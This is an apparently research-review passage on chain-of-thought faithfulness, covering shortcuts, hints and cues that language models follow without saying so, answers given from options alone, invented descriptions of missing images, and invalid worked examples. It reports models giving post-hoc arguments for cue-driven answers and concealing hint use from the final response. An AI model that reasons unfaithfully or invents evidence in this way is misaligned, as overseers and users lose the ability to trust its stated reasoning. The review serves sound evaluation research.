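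Grading faithfulness is harder still, because graders can't see what produced the answer. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label over 1,000 chains from four models on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. The experts judged 185 of the 790 chains with correct answers, or 23%, to be unfaithful. Their agreement was high, but only after they had discussed disputed cases and discarded those they couldn't resolve. They also had to rely on signs in the text, such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. A model that skips a step may have done the work internally, so the 23% is the share of these chains that looked unfaithful. The best automatic judge of whole chains matched the experts unevenly, with F1 scores (which penalize both missed cases and false alarms) ranging from 42 to 79 out of 100 across models and subjects.

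### Surface cue, memory or luck

An unsound solution can reach the right answer because something in the problem suggests it, because the model remembers it from training, or because a bad method happens to produce it. Readers can rarely tell which from the text alone. Llama's answer of 245 looks memorized, since the problem comes from a published contest. But 256 random guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one about 23% of the time, so it could also be a lucky guess if the researchers picked the solution from that many attempts.

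Mang and colleagues tested whether their model could produce answers without any steps by making it give only a final answer and collecting its 64 most likely candidates. Depending on the benchmark, these included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, while 64 different random guesses would succeed on only 6.4% of AIME problems. The candidates included the correct answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other kinds of false positive. The taxonomy includes only 21 miracle steps, so chance may explain part of this gap. Mang and colleagues conclude that memory is probably a significant cause of miracle steps, though they acknowledge that their evidence is only a correlation.

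One of their own examples suggests another explanation. An AIME 2024 problem asks how many whole numbers up to 2024 have a certain property, and the answer is 809, almost exactly two fifths of 2024. The model's candidates included 809, but also 1012, 675, 1350 and 506, which are almost exactly a half, a third, two thirds and a quarter of 2024. The model seems to have been trying simple fractions of a number in the question, which is closer to using a surface cue than to remembering the answer. The test shows that a model can often get near an answer without writing any steps. It doesn't show whether the model remembered the answer or estimated it well, or whether it had settled on its answer before it wrote the faulty solution.

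The Putnam study is a better test of whether the model remembered the answers, because Arcuschin and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on ten problems from the December 2024 exam, which took place after the model's stated training cutoff. The screening flagged 17 shortcuts in solutions with correct answers, and a human reviewer confirmed 14. The ten problems included the equation with the answer n = 1. The model is therefore unlikely to have remembered the official answer, although the researchers do not rule out that some of the material reached the training data. A surface cue is a more plausible explanation, because n = 1 is a natural guess once the first small example works and the next one fails.

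They also tested whether the shortcuts were one-off accidents by having Claude solve each of the 13 problems with a confirmed shortcut twice more. Of the 26 new solutions, 17 contained a shortcut, so shortcuts evidently recur on certain problems. Only 5 of those 17 solutions were correct, compared with 8 of the 9 without a shortcut. A correct answer was therefore evidence of better reasoning on these problems, since it lowered the chance of a shortcut from 65% to 38%. But 38% is still high, and the sample is small.

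It is easiest to show that a correct answer was lucky when someone can work out why the bad method produced it. This can be done for the reflected point, where changing six applications to four breaks the method, and for the physics question about values below 14, where a threshold between 11.79 and 11.85 would have exposed the mistake. None of the studies systematically altered its mathematics or physics problems in this way, so their results don't show how many of the false positives came from surface cues.

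### Unpublished problems

New problems rule out one of the three explanations. If a model gave the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, the researchers would first have to make sure their own answers were right. Yeadon and colleagues found that 16 of the 99 reference answers they checked closely were wrong or made no physical sense.

If the calculations were unpublished, the model could not have memorized their answers or worked solutions. It could still have drawn on similar calculations in the literature, as a physicist would. The wording of a question can also reveal something about the answer, such as which variables it should contain or its value in a simple special case. But such cues would have to lead to the exact result almost every time to explain 49 correct answers out of 50. Even if half of all guesses were correct, a very generous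 assumption for research calculations, one wrong answer would imply about two guesses and 48 problems solved without guessing. The score would cover only final answers, though, so some solutions might still contain the kind of harmless or repaired errors that were common in the physics study.

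## Tests that withhold part of the question

Grading reasoning steps is slow, and graders often disagree. A researcher can test a model faster by deleting something the reasoning depends on and scoring only the final answers. If the model still beats chance, either something in the remaining text predicts the answer or the model has memorized the problem. In Mira's puzzle, a researcher could withhold the facts and rules and show only the goal, "Mira is brave". The model could not derive the answer from the goal alone, so if it did well on many such goals, it would have to be using their wording, such as the presence of "not", or answers it had memorized.

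A test can contain cues even if a model scores at chance when part of the question is withheld, because some cues depend on both parts. For example, removing the rules from ProofWriter also removes its matching-rule cue.

Blind guessing among four options scores 25% on average, and on 1,000 questions the score would usually fall within three points of that. A model that can rule out one option on every question and guesses among the rest averages 33%, and one that can rule out two averages 50%. By the usual correction for guessing, a score of 55.7% would mean that a model identified the answer on about 41% of the questions and guessed blindly on the rest.

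### Answer options without the question

GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a school science test, when it saw only the answer options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models 1,000 questions from each of three tests: ARC, MMLU (57 subjects, from history to logic) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions). The models answered with and without the question, both directly and after step-by-step reasoning. When the researchers withheld the question, they told the model so in the prompt and instructed it to use any strategy necessary.

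All 12 models scored well above chance when given only the answer options. The table gives accuracy for six of them, as a percentage of all questions.

| Model, seeing only the options | ARC, direct answer | ARC, with reasoning | MMLU, direct answer | MMLU, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
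| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Command R | 45.3 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 40.4 |

For these six models, reasoning added an average of about 2.7 points on ARC and 2 on MMLU. Across all 12 models and three tests, it improved accuracy in 15 of 36 cases when the models were given only the answer options, compared with 25 of 36 when they also had the question.

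On ARC and MMLU, the models did much better with the question than without it. But on SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R did almost as well without the question as with it when they answered directly, so their direct answers may have come largely from the options even when they had the question. Reasoning noticeably widened the gap between their scores with and without the question, which suggests that the written steps helped them use it.

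Balepur and colleagues also had GPT-5 Mini reason at greater length. Its options-only accuracy rose only slightly, which they take as a sign that short and long chains use similar strategies. But longer reasoning did not significantly improve accuracy on complete questions either, so this result is weak evidence about shortcuts in particular.

### Picking the odd one out and inferring the question

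Balepur and colleagues read 180 chains that three models wrote for ARC to see how the models chose answers without the question. Some chains relied on shallow cues. In one, the model favored 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Another question asked which of four items best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the options, correctly chose the car engine, but its reason was that the others belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

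Other chains listed facts about the options, ruled out false statements or guessed at the missing question. Given only the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum, one model wrote that trees were the only renewable resource and aluminum the only metal. It then wrote that a question about renewable resources was more likely, and correctly chose trees.

A model can work out the question this way only if it knows which resources are renewable, and the question tests that knowledge. Balepur and colleagues compare this to students using partial knowledge to make an informed guess. They conclude that above-chance accuracy without the question does not by itself prove that a model used a shallow shortcut. On ARC, chains with shallow cues had about half the odds of reaching the correct answer, but there was no clear difference on MMLU.

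The researchers' other evidence is not conclusive. When a chain of thought on ARC included a guess at the missing question, the guess matched the real question for 83% of correct answers and 9% of wrong ones. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. The low match rate for wrong answers is almost inevitable, because a question that fits a wrong option will rarely match the original. The high rate for correct answers is stronger evidence, but a model could also choose trees as the odd one out and then think of the obvious question. It might also remember the question from training, which the researchers could not rule out.

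Even when a model uses real knowledge, its score is not a good measure of whether it could answer without the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue that multiple-choice tests measure the ability to tell a right answer from wrong ones, which is easier than producing it. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, which has four options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a revised version with ten. Blind guessing would score 25% and 10%, so the extra options made guessing harder but gave the model much stronger cues. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the new wrong options, which may have made them easier to recognize. These scores show what a trained model can extract from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model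 that also sees the question might not use the same cues.

### How BenchMarker separates the two

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a tool for checking multiple-choice tests, tries to separate shallow guessing from inferring the question. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answer from the options alone and then guess the question. GPT-5 judges whether each guess means the same as the real question. The tool flags a shortcut only when a majority of the three models answer correctly but guess the wrong question.

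One example has the options soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model could pick the soda can by working out that the question is about recycling, or it could use a shortcut and pick it because it is the only drink.

The researchers checked up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 tests. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, the models could answer 83% of the questions from the options alone, but BenchMarker flagged only 6% as having shortcuts. It flagged 12% of MMLU, 23% of SocialIQA (a test about social situations) and 31% of HellaSwag (which asks how a passage continues). GPT-5's verdicts on the questions the models had guessed matched human judgments 82% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other (84%).

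BenchMarker can flag a question that has no cue, because a model with the wrong question can still guess the right answer. If three models guessed blindly and independently among four options, at least two would be right on about 16% of questions. Luck could explain much of MMLU's 12%, but probably not HellaSwag's 31%. The tool can also miss memorization, because a model that recognizes the options may recall the real question. This is a serious possibility for TruthfulQA and MMLU, since a separate check found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions and 45% of MMLU's online.

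The shortcuts seem to matter less when models are given the whole question. Ten models averaged 77% on both flagged and unflagged questions, and removing the flagged ones did not change their ranking. SuperGPQA was an exception, with 53% on flagged questions and 47% on the rest. Cues might well matter more on a test this hard, because the models can solve fewer questions properly.

### Questions without the image

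Withholding an image tests the chain of thought as well as the answer, because a model must invent any description of the missing image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent 200 questions about images, without the images, to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

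Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six established tests without telling the models. Four leading models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average, and their chains of thought looked much like those they wrote with the images. A correct answer that rests on a description of a missing image is a false positive, because the evidence for it does not exist.

The 70–80% figure includes answers that a model would get right by guessing at random. To correct for this, the table compares how far above chance each model scored with and without images on two tests. Both tests have five options per question, so chance is 20%. The scores without images come from counts that Asadi and colleagues report for a related experiment.

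| Test and model | With images | Without images | Share of accuracy kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy), GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine), GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
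| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the best scores with images and the worst without them, so higher scores on these tests do not necessarily mean that a model relies more on the text. Refusals to answer may also have lowered its scores without images.

The wording of the prompt also affects results. GPT-5.1 did worse on three tests when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. They suggest that a model can use some patterns when it assumes an image is present that it does not use when guessing, though GPT-5.1 may simply have become more cautious. Either way, a test may underestimate how much a model can get from the rest of the question if the model is told what is missing.

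*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, where chance was 20%. The text of many questions was little more than "What is the diagnosis?", so without the image, most of the information was in the options. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score fell to exactly 20% without images and rose to 90.9% with them. GPT-5 had evidently been using the original options, either as clues to the answer or to recognize a question it had seen before.

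GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer, which is the right response when the evidence is missing.

Those prompts asked only for an answer, but when Gu and colleagues separately read the models' explanations, they found correct answers supported by invented visual findings. *OpenMedReason* (2026) replaced real images with blank ones and found that five models' accuracy dropped by roughly 25%, while their reasoning scores fell by 30–51%. The models could still recall general medical facts but had more trouble connecting them to the case.

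### What models do with the whole question

A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it is given. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to teaching a person from examples that contain giveaways. A student who sees only the giveaways has to rely on them, but a student who sees the whole problem may learn to solve it properly.

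One study tested whether a natural language inference model uses the premise even when a simple model could label the example correctly from cues in the hypothesis. The study edited each premise so that the correct label changed, but left the hypothesis unchanged. A RoBERTa model trained on complete examples followed the new premise in 76–90% of cases for five of the six kinds of label change on the SNLI dataset, but in only 42% for changes from neutral to entailment. The model was therefore mostly using the premise, although cues may still have misled it in some cases.

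Removing part of a question also gives the model an unusual input, so it may not behave as it normally does. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues therefore recommend replacing that part with one from another example and checking whether the answer changes. They found that reliance on cues varied by task and dataset. GPT-3 became less responsive to these replacements as they added demonstrations to its prompt, even though its accuracy improved.

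Testing a model without an image can understate how much it uses the image when it has one. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked models yes-or-no questions about whether a finding was present in a chest X-ray. Without any image, Qwen3-VL-32B repeated 64% of the answers it had got right with the original X-ray. When the researchers swapped in another patient's X-ray, the model changed 48% of its correct answers if the new X-ray had the opposite correct answer, but only 26% if the correct answer was the same. The model was therefore responding to the medical content of the images, though it still kept about half of its answers when they should have changed.

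Gu and colleagues' results support a similar conclusion about GPT-5. They took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, which they treat as a sign of brittle shortcuts. But a model that ignored the images would have kept its old answers and scored at most about 17%, because every answer that had been correct was now wrong. GPT-5 must therefore have switched to the new correct answer on at least a third of the questions.

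## Cues planted in the prompt and worked examples with invalid reasoning

Researchers can plant a cue that favors one answer and ask the question with and without it. If the answer changes, the cue probably helped to produce it, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the cue.

### Answers that are always A

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues planted cues in prompts to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version they reordered the options in the example questions so that the correct answer was always A. In another, the user suggested an answer. Barez and colleagues report that the cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The chains of thought never included any reference to the reordering, and when a cue led a model to a wrong answer, the chain contained a detailed argument for that answer.

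In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, a follow-up that Turpin co-wrote, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) tested nine cues on GPT-3.5 Turbo. For most cues, they measured how often the model chose a particular wrong option with the cue and subtracted how often it chose that option without the cue, since a model sometimes picks the wrong option anyway.

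| Cue pointing to a wrong answer | Increase in answers that match it |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact about a letter in that option | 14 points |
| The user suggests that option | 23 points |
| A demonstration gives the same question with the wrong answer | 36 points |
| A black square marks the correct option in every demonstration and a wrong one in the question | 52 points |
| The prompt includes an argument for that option | 67 points |

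Chua and colleagues then read 1,040 answers that matched a cue, some of them from retrained versions of the model. The chains never mentioned most of the cues. Chains from the original GPT-3.5 mentioned only the user's suggestion and the written argument, and did so 4% of the time.

Some of these chains would have passed a check of their logic. On MMLU, 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses gave a logically valid argument for the answer that the cue favored. A valid argument for a wrong answer must have at least one false premise, which only a reader who knows the subject can catch. In one example, the model first reasoned that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants. With a cue pointing to a different option, it reasoned that oil breaks down and increases those nutrients.

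The problem persists in later models. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) repeated the reordering experiment, with the correct answer always first in the demonstrations, and compared models trained for reasoning, such as QwQ-32B, with ordinary ones. The reasoning models were somewhat more likely to mention an asterisk beside the correct options, but both groups rarely mentioned the answer's position.

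### Hints given to reasoning models

In a 2025 study, Anthropic put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Barez and colleagues report that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

They also describe a case in which researchers looked inside the network. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps, including a cosine of 0.8, and arrived at 4. The steps seemed to lead to the answer, but the analysis showed that the model had worked backward from the hint, choosing 0.8 because 4/5 is 0.8.

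Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the Anthropic test on 12 open-weight models. Each of 498 questions came with a hint toward a randomly chosen wrong option. Young counted a model as influenced if it chose the hinted option with the hint but a different option without it. This happened in 10,276 runs with a written hint, about a third of the total. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain acknowledged relying on the hint. A second method searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models.

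| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, by Claude's count | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata includes an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

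By Claude's count, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size did not predict the rate. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost double its 39% in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgment, and that the model itself may have changed between the studies. Given these differences, the higher figures are not good evidence that models have become more faithful.

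Whether a chain counts as faithful about the professor hint depends heavily on the definition of faithfulness. The keyword search accepted any chain with a phrase such as "the professor believes", while Claude judged whether the answer depended on the hint. Many chains probably mentioned the professor but presented the answer as independently derived. Whether that is faithful is partly a matter of taste, though a reader would at least know that the hint was there.

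Some chains may also leave out the hint because it did not affect the answer. Models can change their answers for no particular reason when a prompt changes slightly. If such changes moved an answer to the hinted option in 2% of runs, they would produce about 120 apparent cases of influence for each kind of hint. These would make up 4% of the cases for the stolen key but 18% of those for the supposed earlier answer, and a chain could not truthfully acknowledge the hint in any of them. The weakest hint would then look the least faithfully reported partly because it had the least effect. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that tests of this kind can overstate unfaithfulness.

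A user who sees only the final response learns much less than someone who reads the whole chain. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used keywords to find references to the hint in 10,506 answers that followed hints. In 55.4% of these cases, the model's thinking mentioned the hint but the response shown to the user did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4% of cases, and neither did in 11.8%. Since some companies hide their models' raw thinking, outsiders would miss most of these acknowledgments.

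How a cue reaches the model also affects whether the model discloses its influence. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a person's preferences, such as political views, before asking for an opinion. In some runs, each model got a plain summary of the preference, and in others it had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails or browsing history. All 15 were less likely to write that they were tailoring the answer when they had to infer the preference, and when the information came through a software tool instead of the user's message. These questions have no correct answers, so the results concern only faithfulness. They suggest that when a test puts an explicit hint in the question, models disclose its influence at close to their highest rate.

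### Why the hint points to a wrong answer

A hint's influence becomes visible when the hint points to a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly without a hint, and follows a hint, right or wrong, on 40% of questions, whether or not it could have solved them on its own.

- A hint to a wrong option spoils 40% of the 90 correct answers. The score falls from 90% to 54%.
- A hint to the right option rescues 40% of the 10 wrong answers. The score rises from 90% to 94%.

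The model follows the hint equally often in both cases, but the effect on the score is nine times larger in the first. In the second, 40 of the 94 correct answers come from the hint, and 36 of those match the answers the model would have given without it.

*CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, so a switch to the hinted wrong answer is unlikely to be a mistake it would have made anyway. The questions are also open-ended, which makes the model unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

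This design leaves out hints that point to the right answer, which matter most for judging correct answers. A model that follows wrong hints without saying so presumably follows right ones too, but there is little evidence on how often it admits this. Young describes a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The rate for helpful hints may be low because the model could solve the puzzles without using them, and so had nothing to acknowledge.

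### Cues in images

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested models that read both images and text on 100 questions asking which of two objects in a photo is closer to the camera. They compared two versions of each question, one with a cue toward the right answer and one with the same cue toward the wrong answer. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint, an asterisk beside an option or the order of the options. Others were in the image, such as a written hint, a thicker box around one object or the object's position on the left or right.

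The researchers examined chains from pairs in which the model was right when the cue helped and wrong when it misled. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, mentioned the cues far more often than other models, whose rate was effectively zero. Even so, they mentioned cues in the image less than cues in the text, and hardly ever mentioned the thicker box or the left-right position. They were also less likely to mention a cue when it pointed to the right answer. This pattern is worrying because it would make correct answers that came from a cue the hardest to spot. But the experiment has the same weakness as the one with helpful hints, because a model that could judge the distance by itself, and was swayed only by the misleading cue, would also be right in one version and wrong in the other.

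Chains often showed signs of a misleading cue even when they did not mention it. In one chain, the model observed that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such reversals were more common when the cue pointed to a wrong answer. When the cue points to the right answer, the model has nothing to reverse, so the chain can read smoothly.

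The same study also used photos that already contained cues. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to classify each bird as a water bird or a land bird, and the background usually matches the type of bird but sometimes doesn't. The table gives label accuracy for five of the 12 models.

| Model | Background matches | Background misleads | Chains that relied on the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-R1 | 93% | 29% | 83% |
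| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93% | 34% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2V-11B | 97% | 49% | 41% |
| o4-mini | 96% | 85% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 90% | 70% |

On matching photos alone, VLM-R1 looks almost as good at recognizing birds as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Suppose a model recognizes the bird in a share *s* of photos and relies on the background in the rest. It would score 100% on matching photos and *s* on misleading ones. VLM-R1's scores are close to this pattern with *s* at about 0.3, so the background may account for around two-thirds of its correct labels on the matching photos. This estimate is rough because the two sets contain different photos, and the misleading ones may be harder for other reasons. Most of VLM-R1's chains cited the background, so this is largely a case of weak reasoning that the model reported openly.

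The CelebA dataset produced the opposite pattern. The task was to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and most of the blond celebrities in the dataset are women. Almost no chain cited gender as a clue. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models cite a cue when relying on it seems reasonable, as with a lake behind a duck, and not when it seems improper. This is plausible, but some models may have relied little on gender, since it made little difference to many of the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92% when gender pointed to the right answer and 87% when it pointed to the wrong one, and VLM-R1 did slightly better in the second case.

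### Questions asked both ways round

Reversing a question can expose a model's preference for one answer, even when the prompt contains no planted cue. Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Unless X and Y are equal, the correct answer to exactly one of these is yes. A model that answers yes to both gets one right, but only because the correct answer to that question matches its preference.

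In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. The chain printed in the paper gives a sound reason, that a place in the Northern Hemisphere cannot be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere. By the same reasoning, the answer to the reversed question is yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the printed chain for that question, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. A reader who saw only the first chain would have no reason to suspect a problem, because it appears only in the answer to the reversed question.

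Arcuschin and colleagues made 4,834 such pairs about films, books, places and other subjects, and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Its answers to all questions of that type leaned toward yes or no by at least five points.
3. It did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that leaning.

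The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 1.84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was much lower for models that reason at length, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

Earlier versions of the study gave rates of 3.2% to 19.6%. The rates fell after the researchers removed more pairs in which the same answer to both questions could be reasonable. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous, so the very low rates could come largely from those pairs. Claude's rate of 0.04% is also low partly because the model was cautious. With a small thinking budget, it gave no clear answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions. With a much larger budget, this fell to 6.5%, and the rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly because the model made up reasons to answer.

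The criteria are otherwise strict. A model that is always right on one question and right 55% of the time on its reverse does not count, even though its preference may have produced many of its correct answers. The rates therefore measure how often a strong preference overrides the facts, not how many correct answers a preference helped to produce.

The researchers do not claim to have proved that the model's preference comes before its argument. Different wording could make the model recall different facts, and in a typical model about half of the unfaithful pairs differed only in the stated facts, such as a film's release date. But in about 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the model used the same facts and changed its argument, which differences in recall cannot explain.

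Reversed pairs also suggest a better way to score a test, which is to give credit only when both answers in a pair are right. Suppose a model reliably answers 60% of the pairs correctly and says yes to every other question. It scores 80% on single questions, because yes is right for half of the rest, but only 60% on pairs. If it instead guesses at random on the rest, it still scores 80% on single questions on average, but 70% on pairs. Scoring by pairs therefore removes the benefit of a fixed preference and halves the benefit of random guessing.

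*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses experiments that alter the input to look for influences nobody planted. It describes chains of thought that leave out important parts of a model's decision, but does not measure how common these omissions are.

### Demonstrations with invalid reasoning

Cues in the prompt can easily change an answer. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the quality of the reasoning in the demonstrations matters by rewriting all of them by hand so that the reasoning made no sense. The answers to the arithmetic problems stayed correct.

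In one demonstration, Leah had 32 chocolates and her sister had 42, and the question is how many are left after they eat 35. The valid version adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version starts with the difference of 10 between the sisters' chocolates, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

The OpenAI model text-davinci-002 scored 48.5% on a sample of 800 GSM8K problems with eight valid demonstrations, 39.5% with eight invalid ones, and 15.4% with demonstrations that gave answers but no reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe the invalid demonstrations as keeping more than 80% of the performance, but that figure includes the 15.4% the model scored without any reasoning to imitate. Valid demonstrations added 33.1 points to that baseline, and invalid ones added 24.1, or 73% as much. On Bamboogle, a set of factual questions that take two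 steps, the share was 76%, although two of the four invalid demonstrations also ended in a wrong answer. With invalid demonstrations, a newer version of the model, text-davinci-003, kept 92% of the gain on GSM8K.

Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, extended the test to BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks that had been difficult for language models. They used Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on computer code, with three demonstrations per task. On average, invalid demonstrations did almost as well as valid ones and better than answers alone, though results varied widely between tasks. One invalid demonstration reduces "not not True" to "not True" on the grounds that English does not permit multiple negatives. It then repeats the mistake, and the two errors cancel out to give the correct answer.

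Schaeffer and colleagues also found mistakes in at least three of the demonstrations that earlier researchers had written as examples of good reasoning. One changes −41 to −61 halfway through, then multiplies −61 by −3 and gets 123, which is the correct product for −41, so the answer is right even though the written reasoning is wrong.

### What the invalid demonstrations do not show

When Wang and colleagues read the chains that the model wrote after invalid demonstrations, they found that almost every correct answer came with valid steps, much like those after valid demonstrations. The experiments therefore don't show that reasoning is unimportant or that any step-like text will do, because they changed only the reasoning in the prompt, and the model solved the problems properly instead of following the bad example.

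Their closest check covered only 20 chains per setting, but its result is consistent with the type of problem, since GSM8K answers can be any number and are hard to reach by accident. Schaeffer and colleagues scored only the final answers, and some of their tasks have few possible answers, so their results are weaker evidence of whether the model's own reasoning was sound.

Another experiment shows that correct answers can follow wrong steps even when the answer is open-ended. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked GPT-4 to decode words in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model decoded one letter per step and then wrote out the word. As in the other studies, its accuracy stayed about the same when the demonstration was full of errors. But with an ordinary demonstration,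 many of its correct answers did not match its own steps. Each row of the table covers 100 seven-letter words.

| Hidden word | Shift | Correct answers | Correct answers after a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 4 places | 53 | 34 | 64% |
| Common word | 13 places | 70 | 55 | 79% |
| Nonsense word | 4 places | 8 | 1 | 13% |
| Nonsense word | 13 places | 26 | 19 | 73% |

If the decoding steps give S, T, A and Z, the model may write "STAY" because it is a real word. Likelihood is then a surface cue, and it often corrects a mistake when the hidden word is common. It can't help with nonsense words, and for those with a shift of four, only one correct answer followed a wrong step. People often use a shift of 13 online to hide spoilers, and Prabhakar and colleagues think GPT-4 had partly memorized how to decode it, which gave it another way to reach the answer.

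GPT-4 needed to write out the letters, even though it did not always follow them. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to work through the letters silently and write an asterisk for each, its performance dropped to about the level it reached without any steps, which was zero for most shifts. The table is consistent with this because a chain with one wrong letter out of seven counts as wrong, even though it narrows down the word considerably.

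### What demonstrations supply

Wang and colleagues tested what the demonstrations contribute by disrupting other parts of them. In one test they shuffled the steps, so a step might use a total that was only calculated later. In another they kept the steps in order but made them irrelevant, so the answer to Leah's problem discussed the length of Patricia's hair and used different numbers. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

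| Demonstrations | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
| Steps out of order | 23.1 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |
| Steps about something else | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |

For the first three models, the order and relevance of the steps mattered much more than their validity. Irrelevant steps were about as bad as no steps, and for text-davinci-002 they were worse. That model imitated them, and 15 of the 20 chains of its reasoning that the researchers read were off topic, often about stock subjects such as cats and dogs. Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained on worked solutions of this kind, did equally well with all the prompts.

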